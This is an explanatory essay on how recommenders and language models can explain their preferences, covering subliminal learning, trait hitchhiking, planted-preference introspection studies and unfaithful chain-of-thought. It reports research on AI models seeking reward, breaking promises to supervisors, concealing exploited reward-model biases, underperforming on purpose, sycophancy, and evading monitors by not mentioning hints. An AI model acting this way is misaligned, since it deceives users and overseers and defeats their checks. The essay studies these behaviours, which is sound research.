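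This makes influence functions a natural tool for finding bad labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min and colleagues reversed some of the labels in preference datasets to imitate judges who favour long or sycophantic answers, then used influence functions to detect the altered comparisons. They knew which labels they had changed, so they could check the results. But finding suspicious labels is easier than explaining a preference, because a ranking can put the altered comparisons near the top even if its estimates of what retraining would do are poor.

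The estimates are also harder to trust for large networks than for an average of five ratings. The curvature is a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but training a large network usually stops before that point.

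### From dozens of ratings to a million comparisons

The users in Ghazimatin and colleagues' experiments each had at most 100 actions. Meta pretrained Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on about 2 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), then collected more than a million comparisons for it.

At that scale, removing a single comparison will almost never change what the model recommends. But if 200,000 comparisons each pushed the model slightly towards specialist brands, removing all of them might change the answer even though removing any one would not. Even if someone could find the full list, it would be too long to be useful. Cahlik and colleagues' summaries lost much of the information in lists of only ten or twenty films.

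Some of the preference may predate the comparisons. Parikh found the link between brand and advice before any tuning, so it would remain even if the developers removed every comparison. The link came from earlier training text, and the developers can't practically remove that text and retrain the model.

Explaining a language model's preference by removing training examples requires removing them in groups and saying what the examples in each group have in common. Citing comparison 48,213 alone would not help a reader understand why the model prefers Brooks. The explanation could be that judges favoured answers that sounded like a specialist's, if removing or relabelling the comparisons where they did so weakened the preference.

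### Describing the preference data in words

Two methods produce candidate descriptions of this kind. In Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, a language model reads pairs of answers and proposes principles that would account for the judges' choices between them, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty". The method groups similar principles, tests how well each one reproduces the original choices, and keeps the best as a short "constitution". A language model given only this constitution should make many of the same choices as the original judges.

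*What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in which the two answers in a pair often differ, rather than starting with proposed principles. A language model names those features, and a regression estimates how each one relates to an answer being chosen. The paper reports that people who vote on LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, which a developer would want to know before training on the votes.

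Both methods can describe the data without the tuned model, so the description would be the same for every model trained on that data, even if the models learned different things from it. Suppose judges chose the longer answer 60% of the time, and the longer answers were also more accurate. One model might learn to write at length and another to check its facts, and a description of the data would fit both equally well.

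Gaebler and colleagues compared ordinary and rubric-based reward models and found that the two kinds passed on very different amounts of gender bias from the same labels. Nobody could have predicted that difference by reading only the labels.

A description can also leave out patterns that its vocabulary doesn't cover. If a language model wouldn't generate a name for a pattern in the answers, neither method will list it, but a model in training might still learn it.

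### A preference the data never mention

The clearest example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then trained a student on the numbers. The student was a copy of the original model without the instruction about owls. After training, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%.

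The training data contained no mention of owls, so searching it would not reveal the reason for the preference. The student generally picked up the teacher's preference only when both were built on the same starting model, or closely matched ones. A student from a different model family, trained on the same numbers, didn't pick it up. That suggests the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls that any careful reader could decode.

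A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends only on a. Both parameters start at 0.

1. Someone makes the teacher like owls by raising a to 1. Its numbers now reflect a + b = 1.
2. The student starts with a = 0 and b = 0, and training pushes it to match the teacher's numbers.
3. Raising either parameter helps equally, so training raises both to 0.5.
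4. The student now matches the numbers exactly, and its liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.5.

If the student were a different model, in which the numbers depended on b and some third parameter, it could match the teacher's numbers without any change in its liking for owls. Cloud and colleagues prove a general result for a teacher and student that share a starting point. If the teacher is one small training step from that point, a small step by the student towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, can't move the student's parameters away from the teacher's overall. The proof covers only small steps, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular preference will carry over.

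The student may not end up with the teacher's preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied teachers that preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. Early in training, the students' colour preferences changed in much the same way whichever colour the teacher preferred. Later the shades competed, and in this cluster the students eventually favoured a related colour over the teacher's own. A developer trying to explain a model's preference for crimson might therefore look for a teacher that preferred crimson and not find one, because the actual teacher preferred a related shade.

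Preferences may pass to a model through scores as well as through text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model trained to write numbers or syllables picked up traits concerning animals from a judge's scores. How well the scores lined up with the trait could change during training. In one experiment, the measure of alignment went from +0.26 to −0.38 within a single run. In another, the student drifted towards smaller numbers, for which the relation between score and trait was negative. A comparison's influence can therefore depend on when the model trains on it, which a single influence estimate for the finished model doesn't capture.

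This bears on Parikh's suspicion that judge models caused the shift towards specialist brands. Subliminal learning shows that the lack of brands in the preference data doesn't rule the data out as a cause. It doesn't establish that the judges were responsible, either. The judges may simply have favoured answers that sound expert, with expert-sounding answers leading to Brooks by way of associations from pretraining. (Both applications are inferences.)

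Removal still works for subliminal learning if the data is removed according to its source. If a developer replaces the owl-loving teacher's numbers with numbers from an ordinary copy of the model, the extra liking for owls should not appear. The useful explanation is then that a model that liked owls wrote the training data, and a developer can give it only by keeping a record of which model wrote or judged each example.

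### Why unrewarded traits spread

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples during training, so there is no fixed set to remove examples from. Researchers can instead follow a trait through training and look for what makes it more common.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Each answer has a trait score s, and a training step multiplies the answer's probability by some factor ω. Then:

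change in average trait = covariance of ω and s + average of (ω × change in s)

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The second term is zero for any trait visible in the answer itself, since an answer that recommends Brooks still recommends Brooks after the model changes. The term can be nonzero for traits measured inside the model, because training can change how the model represents them.

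Suppose that a model gives four answers equally often, and that training rewards only detail (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Recommends Brooks? | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Yes | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
| Detailed | Yes | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
| Detailed | No | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
| Short | No | 25% | 0.4 | 10% |

Recommendations for Brooks rise from 50% to 60%, which matches the covariance of 0.1. The reward had nothing to do with brands. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they rewarded a hidden quality and varied its correlation with an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. It couldn't spread if none of the possible answers showed it.

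They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion from the user, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run, but the underlying problems were the same. Another set of runs had no suggestions.

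The researchers measured sycophancy by giving the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and checking how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the user had suggested it. After training with suggestions that were right at least half the time, models followed almost every wrong suggestion. The Price equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

The close match shows only that sampling a limited number of answers is accurate enough. It doesn't show why the answers with the trait gained probability, because the equation is true by definition and computing ω requires the model from after the training step, so the estimates describe a change that has already happened.

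Varying the accuracy of the suggestions is much better evidence of the cause, because the researchers kept the arithmetic the same, changed one property of the training data, and saw different behaviour. It also suggests that training reinforced sycophancy itself, rather than producing it as a side effect of something else. Following suggestions could increase the reward even though the reward was not defined in terms of them. The example question has four options, so guessing is right 25% of the time, while following a suggestion that is right half the time gets twice as much reward on average.

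Soubki and colleagues' comparison with the long-tailed widowbird has the same problem. They present the male's long tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. But in the experiment they cite, males whose tails a researcher had lengthened with glued-on feathers mated more successfully. The covariance between a trait and the reward doesn't show whether the trait helps to earn the reward or merely occurs alongside it. Someone has to alter the trait or the training to find out.

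### More varied training

On December 3, 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a related framework. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure and compare explanations they have so far mostly argued about in words. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward, where the model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

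An invented example shows why this could happen. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one kind of puzzle, a trick that works only on that puzzle has 1,000 chances to improve. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each such trick has only 10 chances, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can improve over all 1,000. This assumes that what the model learns about graders on one puzzle carries over to the next, and that thinking about the grader earns a higher score than solving the puzzle directly. Variety would also favour harmless skills that are useful in many settings, such as arithmetic.

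The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted something different from its users or developers, and the later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The replication was a project for a training course, on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does count against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety. That would require training similar models on more and less varied tasks with the same computing budget.

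Later training can also weaken a preference without opposing it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied models that had been trained to prefer cheese and to favour America, then trained further with reinforcement learning. After a control run on harmless prompts, with no reward against either preference, the preference for cheese was 90.0–99.7% and the one for America was 18.8–89.0%, depending on the setup. After ordinary training on coding, the preference for America was 59.5% in one kind of model and 77.0% in another. A finished model may therefore lack a preference that its earlier training data taught it, and only saved versions from the intermediate stages would show this.

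For Brooks, a practical version of the removal test would change one ingredient of training at a time. Parikh's comparison of stages shows that DPO shifted the choice of brand. Researchers could repeat DPO from the same starting model with the same pairs of answers, but have people or a different model decide which answer in each pair is better. If the shift towards specialist brands disappeared, the original judge's choices would be part of the cause. If the shift remained, the cause would more likely lie in the answers themselves or the starting model.

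## Planted preferences: can a language model report its own reasons?

Few people outside an AI company can repeat preference tuning with different judges, but any runner can ask a chatbot why it recommends Brooks shoes. The chatbot will probably answer fluently, perhaps citing cushioning and fit, though the runner has nothing to compare the answer with.

Ordinary recommender data don't include a right answer either. A film site records that Joe gave a film four stars, but not how much he cared about the plot or the acting.

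Researchers can test whether a model reports its preferences accurately by planting one. They choose a preference, train the model to act on it, and then ask the model about it. They know what the answer should be because they chose the preference.

### A hundred characters with random tastes

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They set up 100 hypothetical decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each kind of choice differed on five attributes, and a random number from −100 to 100 set how much the character cared about each one. The character always picked the option with the higher score:

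score = sum of (weight × value) over the five attributes

In this invented example, the values run from 0 (the lowest on offer) to 1 (the highest):

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural light | 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling height | −80 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Floor space | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quiet | −20 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Walkability | 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | | 25 | 5 |

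Macbeth takes the darker condo because he dislikes high ceilings. Common sense wouldn't suggest that reason, so a model can't get it right by guessing what most buyers want.

The experiment then had four steps:

1. The researchers trained each model on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training data.
2. Each model made 50 new choices per character. A logistic regression found the weights that best accounted for them.
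3. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to imagine making such a choice and report only its five weights. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers.
4. They compared the reported weights with the weights from step 2.

Step 2 is needed because a model may not learn exactly what the researchers tried to teach it. The learned weights had correlations of .84 and .87 with the planted ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The separate conversations in step 3 kept the models from working out the weights from their earlier choices.

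| Reports compared with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reports from the untuned model | .10 | −.01 |
| Planted preferences, reports from the tuned model | .54 | .50 |
| Planted preferences, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Unplanted preferences, before training on accurate reports | .46 | .40 |
| Unplanted preferences, after training on accurate reports | .71 | .70 |

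The untuned models could only guess, and their guesses were nearly useless, so the tuned models' reports must have drawn on something they learned from the 5,000 choices.

For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The last two rows cover choices by 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models weren't trained on these choices, so they relied on what they had already learned about each character's likely tastes.

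### What a correlation of .54 is worth

Squaring .54 gives .29, so GPT-4o's reports account for about 29% of the variation in its weights. A reader with a single report might find another figure more useful. If weights and reports both followed a bell curve, a reported weight would have the right sign about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At .74, the figure would be about 77%. (This is a rough calculation from the correlations, since Plunkett and colleagues drew the planted weights evenly from the whole range.)

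So when GPT-4o reports that its Macbeth likes high ceilings, there is roughly a one in three chance that its Macbeth prefers low ones. These reports are accurate enough to suggest what a researcher should test next, but they are a poor basis for believing a single explanation of a choice. Each report was also an average of ten answers, and a single answer would probably be even less reliable.

The correlation could also understate the models' accuracy. Fifty choices don't determine five weights exactly, and errors in the estimated weights lower the correlation even when the report is right.

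### Does the model look inward?

Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to introspect but take no position on whether the models did. Training a model to choose low ceilings may, as a side effect, have trained it to report a preference for low ceilings. The report would then be accurate even if the model produced it without using any information about how it chooses.

The same doubt applies to an earlier result. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as preferring gambles to safe payments, and found that the models could then describe these tendencies without being trained to, which they called behavioural self-awareness. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced it in the same three settings with a very small change to a single layer of each model. Self-awareness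 appeared in 100% of answers for risky choices, 85% for writing insecure code, and 56% to 66% for a game of getting someone to say a secret word.

Bozoukov and colleagues could produce nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity. The list for risk and the list for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and applying one in the other setting produced self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time. This counts against a general ability to inspect oneself. One of the test questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model with a general pull towards risk might answer "risk" for the same reason that it picks the gamble, in which case the answer is one more risky choice and not a report about the others. (That reading is an inference.)

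*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Betley and colleagues' result requires the model to use privileged access to its own internals, and that such self-awareness comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. Its evidence includes an experiment in which researchers trained only a fixed list of numbers, and the model could still describe its taste for risk. But the same finding is consistent with one general tendency producing both the model's risky choices and its description of itself.

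In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the prompt, and the model must represent its own state as a state, not merely be affected by it. They show how easily a study can fail the first condition. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted them just as well.

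Plunkett and colleagues' experiment is protected against that problem because its weights were random. Singh and colleagues credit it with strong controls but point out that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from observing a decision as it happens. A person can likewise know they dislike cilantro without observing themselves dislike it.

For someone asking about Brooks, the distinction matters mainly when a model changes. If later training removed the preference but left the stored statement, the model would keep giving a reason that no longer applied.

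### When the reports fail

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models, whose networks they could examine. Models of every size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9 between their choices and the planted weights. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report those weights.

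Even then, the reports lagged behind the choices. In a more carefully tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter model, the results at two points in training were:

| Training step | Choices match planted weights | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

Between these two points, the model's choices improved modestly, but its statements about itself went from nearly worthless to better than GPT-4o's, a change that testing only its choices would have missed. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the final correlation was negative, so the opposite of what they reported would have been closer to the truth. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this.

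The researchers suggest that the lag arises because the mechanism for putting a preference into words may need to find that preference in one of the network's early layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a medium-sized model, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers didn't help. The lag may be specific to Qwen3, since the researchers didn't see it in Gemma 4, although there too only the larger model reported well.

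Atkinson and colleagues call a report "faithful" if it matches the model's choices. Under the definition used so far, a faithful report would also have to name what produced those choices, which is closer to what they call "grounding". To test for grounding, they trained 32 pairs of models, each with one good reporter and one poor one. They then estimated which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap between the two averaged .34 in the good reporters and .08 in the poor ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern.

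They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and ran the other task. The good reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the trained behaviour. This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can share a cause with the choice it describes. But the two groups' scores overlap, so we can't conclude from a low score that a particular model's report is false. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

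### Behaviour that nobody planted

No one chose a real chatbot's preference for Brooks, so the last two rows of Plunkett and colleagues' results look the most relevant, but they are also the hardest to interpret. If a model predicts that Jean Valjean would want cheap cereal, that prediction could produce both its choice and its report, and another model that makes the same prediction could give the same report.

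Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, built their study around this problem. They measured how often 12 model configurations did certain things across nine sets of tests. These included giving up a correct answer when a user objected, lying under pressure and breaking rules while carrying out a task. They then asked each model to predict its own rates, and compared the predictions with several alternatives:

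| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general and shown the same questions | .28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the same questions | .35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | .53 |

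The predictions were just as accurate when the question did not mention the model. They reflected roughly how AI assistants behave in general, and a model's predictions about itself matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own. The frontier models in the study were no better in this respect.

Asking in the second person did lead models to estimate their own rates of harmful behaviour as 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general. On the sycophancy test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to an objection, whatever the subject.

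Recommender researchers have long used a similar control. A recommender that claims to know Joe's taste should at least beat a list of the most popular films, which takes no account of Joe. Likewise, if a model says it chose Brooks for the cushioning, a useful check is whether other models give the same reason for their own, different recommendations. If they do, the answer tells the runner what people usually say about running shoes. (The comparison with recommenders is an inference.)

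Both studies found that training improved self-reports, but their results differ on how far the improvement extends. Plunkett and colleagues found that it carried over to new characters. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour and found that the gains were narrow. The training also changed that behaviour, so the tuned model's reports partly described how it behaved before training. The two results may differ because Plunkett and colleagues' new characters posed the same kind of problem as the old ones, weighing five attributes. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the improvement extends to other kinds of processes.

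### Hints that models follow without saying so

In all these experiments, researchers asked the models to report their reasons. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader might assume that this text gives the reasons for the answer.

In the standard check, researchers plant a hint instead of a preference. They add a line to a question suggesting a particular answer, then check whether the model switches to that answer and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues ran this check in 2023, and Chen and colleagues did in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises both studies as showing that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it.

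*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful way to calculate the rate. It uses only questions that the model gets right without the hint, and the hint always suggests a wrong answer:

acknowledgment rate = switches where the reasoning credits the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning attributes 15 of them to the hint, the rate is 30%. Because the questions are open-ended, a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

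Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave models hints about what the user prefers. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, a cue showed that the user was liberal or conservative. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had apparently just used. Among answers that took the user's side, the researchers counted how often the model stated in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor the answer to the user.

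All 15 open models tested stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1 32B). They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. There was a related gap in how often models followed the cue without saying so. Instructing the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

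These rates need some care. A different judge model gave higher figures for every model tested, though it reproduced the main pattern. Each question also has only two sides, so some answers will match the user's preference by coincidence, and then there is no influence to mention. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model didn't commit itself without the cue. But if cues from tools influence fewer answers, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches, which could account for part of the gap. (This objection is an inference from the design.)

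The reasoning also did little to help a monitor. Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, score transcripts for signs that the answer was tailored to the user. In pairs where only one transcript followed the preference, Luna scored that one higher 71% to 73% of the time. Access to the reasoning accounted for at most about two percentage points of that.

Planted hints test only the influences that researchers thought to plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work that found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints by looking for contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model may need to write out the steps of a long calculation, but it can name a brand of shoe without doing so. Written reasoning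 is therefore probably least reliable for preferences like the one the runner is asking about, though none of these studies tests that directly.

### Being able to report and choosing to report

A model that doesn't mention a hint might have no usable information about what swayed it, or it might have the information and leave it out. Plunkett and colleagues draw this distinction. Their experiment tests whether models can report a specific influence when prompted, whereas the hint tests measure whether models do so spontaneously. A correlation of .74 in the first kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result in the second.

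Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Asked 100 general questions about its behaviour, the model admitted to 2 of its 52 habits of exploiting these biases.

The researchers then attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They had trained it on hundreds of other models, each with a known planted behaviour, to make those models describe what they had learned. With the adapter attached, the concealing model reported 16 of the 52 habits. The researchers had not trained the adapter on this model, so the model must already have contained information about those habits that its ordinary answers left out.

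The adapter never got the model to state the aim behind its habits, which was to score well with reward models. Someone who asked why it wrote as it did would have received a list of habits but not the reason for them. The adapter also raises false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours.

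### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model may leave out its real reason, researchers need a way to test for that reason without asking the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for one possible reason, the wish to please whatever is scoring the answer. Its July 2026 experiment on early and late versions of o3 was a counterfactual test in which the researchers changed a belief instead of a word or a film.

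They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that required promising a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and that the copies could finish only by breaking the promise.

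| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader wants the task finished | Promises broken when the grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The two copies of the late version started out the same but had read different things about who wanted what. The copy that usually kept its promise might well have said that it valued honesty, but the other copy's behaviour suggests that this honesty depended heavily on what the first copy believed the grader rewarded.

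The documents had to give two parties opposing preferences because a model could attribute one party's preference to another. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents in which European law favoured a certain coding style, and it inferred that the leadership favoured that style too. If the documents had included only one party, a change in the model's behaviour could have reflected an attempt to please almost anyone.

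Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with planted loyalties. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership.

| Planted loyalty | Named it when asked directly | Acted on it in new conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 99% | 67% |
| Users | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

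All three models stated their loyalty more consistently than they acted on it. Unlike Plunkett and colleagues' training data, the text that planted these loyalties included reasoning that stated them outright, so the models could have been repeating what they had read. The belief test generally identified the right party, but the model loyal to users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model rather than a fault in the test.

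The researchers could compare written reasoning with actions in o3 itself. On tasks designed to bring out this tendency, the early and late versions wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Each version therefore took such actions without writing about the grader in at least 7% of transcripts.

The evidence comes from one training run without safety training, so it doesn't describe the o3 that people used. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended belief. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking less common than before, probably because they contained so much about honesty. Even so, comparing the two copies gives better evidence about this reason than either copy's own account would.

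### How well people know their own reasons

People also have a mixed record of explaining themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices and mostly infer their explanations afterwards. Zhang and Chen appealed to a similar view of people when they defended post-hoc explanations.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found people more accurate than that view suggests. Each participant made 100 choices between options with nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of rental homes, and .57 in a study of films.

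Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because around half of the participants in the homes studies relied on a single attribute and had only to name it. When such participants were excluded, the averages fell to .75 and .82 for homes and .52 for films. The result for films matters for recommenders because an explanation such as "because you like quirky comedies" is a claim about users' own taste, which they can check, but less reliably than one might assume.

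Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models' correlation of about .75 is close to the best human result they knew of, about .80. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figure pools the weights of all the characters. People also reported just after making 100 choices, which they could remember and draw conclusions from, whereas the models reported in separate conversations.

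To test whether people were merely drawing such conclusions, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The participants were more accurate about themselves than the observers were, which suggests that they knew something the choices didn't reveal. Blandfort and Pawar ran a similar comparison for language models. They gave a model's record of past behaviour to that model and to a different one acting as an analyst. The analyst's predictions had a correlation of .28 with the model's behaviour, compared with .19 for the model's own predictions. The two studies used very different tasks, choosing a home and lying under pressure. But on this evidence, someone who wants to know what a chatbot tends to recommend would do better to give its past answers to another model than to ask the chatbot.

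## User experiments: do explanations help people judge what is recommended?

Since the early 2000s, recommender researchers have also tested whether explanations help people choose well, regardless of how the recommendation was produced. In the experiments below, the explanations report real ratings, features or reviews. But a true explanation can leave a lot out, and the choice of what to include affects what people decide.

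### Wanting the film and judging the book

In their 2000 survey of MovieLens users, Herlocker and colleagues compared 21 styles of explanation by how much each made people want to see the film. The most persuasive was a bar chart of similar users' ratings, grouped into good, middling and bad. Mentioning a favourite actor or actress was also persuasive, although Tintarev and Masthoff note that responses varied widely, perhaps because some people care more about actors than others do.

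This tests persuasiveness, so an explanation that gets someone to see a film counts as a success even if they hate it. In 2005 Bilgic and Mooney asked instead whether explanations help people judge a book correctly, and introduced the two-rating test that Tintarev and Masthoff later adopted. Their 34 participants rated a book from its explanation, then rated it again after learning more about it online. The study covered 53 recommendations and three styles of explanation: Herlocker's chart, a list of keywords from the book's description, and the list of influential past ratings from LIBRA, Bilgic and Mooney's own recommender.

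| Explanation | Average first rating minus second (five-point scale) | Correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of similar users' ratings | +0.74 | −0.02 |
| Keywords | 0 | 0.34 |
| Influential past ratings | 0 | 0.23 |

The chart made people overrate books by about three quarters of a point. It also didn't help them tell which books they would like, since the two ratings were unrelated.

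Both columns are necessary. If an explanation makes someone overrate one book by two points and underrate another by two, the average error is zero, but the correlation would show that both judgments are badly wrong.

The chart may have failed because of how recommendations work. A system that picks books similar users liked will produce a chart full of good ratings for nearly every book it picks. The chart is accurate, but it looks much the same for a book the reader will love and one they will abandon. (This explanation is an inference.)

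The study was small, and because nobody read the books, the second rating was only a better-informed guess. With 53 pairs of ratings, the correlation of 0.23 for influence explanations is compatible with a true value from about −0.04 to 0.47, so they may have been no better than the chart at separating good books from bad. The range for keyword explanations is about 0.08 to 0.56.

### People preferred the explanations that helped them less

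Tintarev and Masthoff expected that explanations would work better if they mentioned the features each person cared about. They tested this on 47 people and 22 digital cameras. Everyone first said which features mattered most to them. The researchers then showed each person four cameras chosen at random, so that the test would include cameras the person wouldn't like, along with one of three kinds of explanation:

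- a bar chart of good, middling and bad reviews
- the camera's price, brand and type, which were the same three features for everyone
- the three features that this person had rated most important, such as price, brand and zoom

Participants rated the explanation and the camera on seven-point scales, read reviews of the camera on Amazon, and then rated the camera again. The error is the absolute difference between the two camera ratings.

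| Explanation | Rating of the explanation | Average error | Gave no first rating of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of reviews | 2.83 | 1.77 | 23.9% |
| Same features for everyone | 2.38 | 1.14 | 16.7% |
| Personalized features | 3.27 | 1.88 | 1.6% |

People liked the personalized explanations more than the fixed ones, but judged the cameras less accurately with the personalized ones. Both differences were statistically significant. In two earlier studies with films, people also judged less accurately with personalized explanations, but those differences could have been due to chance.

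The missing ratings complicate the comparison, because people who couldn't form an opinion from the fixed features don't count towards the error. But the missing ratings are unlikely to account for the whole difference, because the missing first ratings would have had to be wrong by about 5.6 points on average, out of a maximum of 6, to cancel the advantage of the fixed features.

Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that personalized explanations lead to stronger opinions, which leave more room for error. Someone who reads that a favourite actor is in a film may expect to love it, and then find that the actor has a minor part. People may also not know which features they need to hear about.

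The Amazon reviews are a weaker point of the study because about 88% of them were good, which probably pushed the second ratings up. All three groups rated the cameras lower at first than they did later, even the group that saw the chart, which Tintarev and Masthoff had expected to cause overrating. Some participants distrusted a chart with only six reviews, or one with no complaints. People who saw a chart of ratings therefore overrated books in one study and underrated cameras in another. The camera chart covered all reviewers instead of similar users, but what people read before the second rating may matter as much as the explanation.

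### An explanation that looked accurate because people didn't answer

To avoid this problem, Tintarev and Masthoff had 48 people watch up to three short films each, such as *The Wrong Trousers* and *Mr. Bean's Christmas*. This time the baseline explanation only mentioned whether the film was among the top 50 short films on the Internet Movie Database. The other two explanations described features such as genre, director and actors, and one of the two was personalized.

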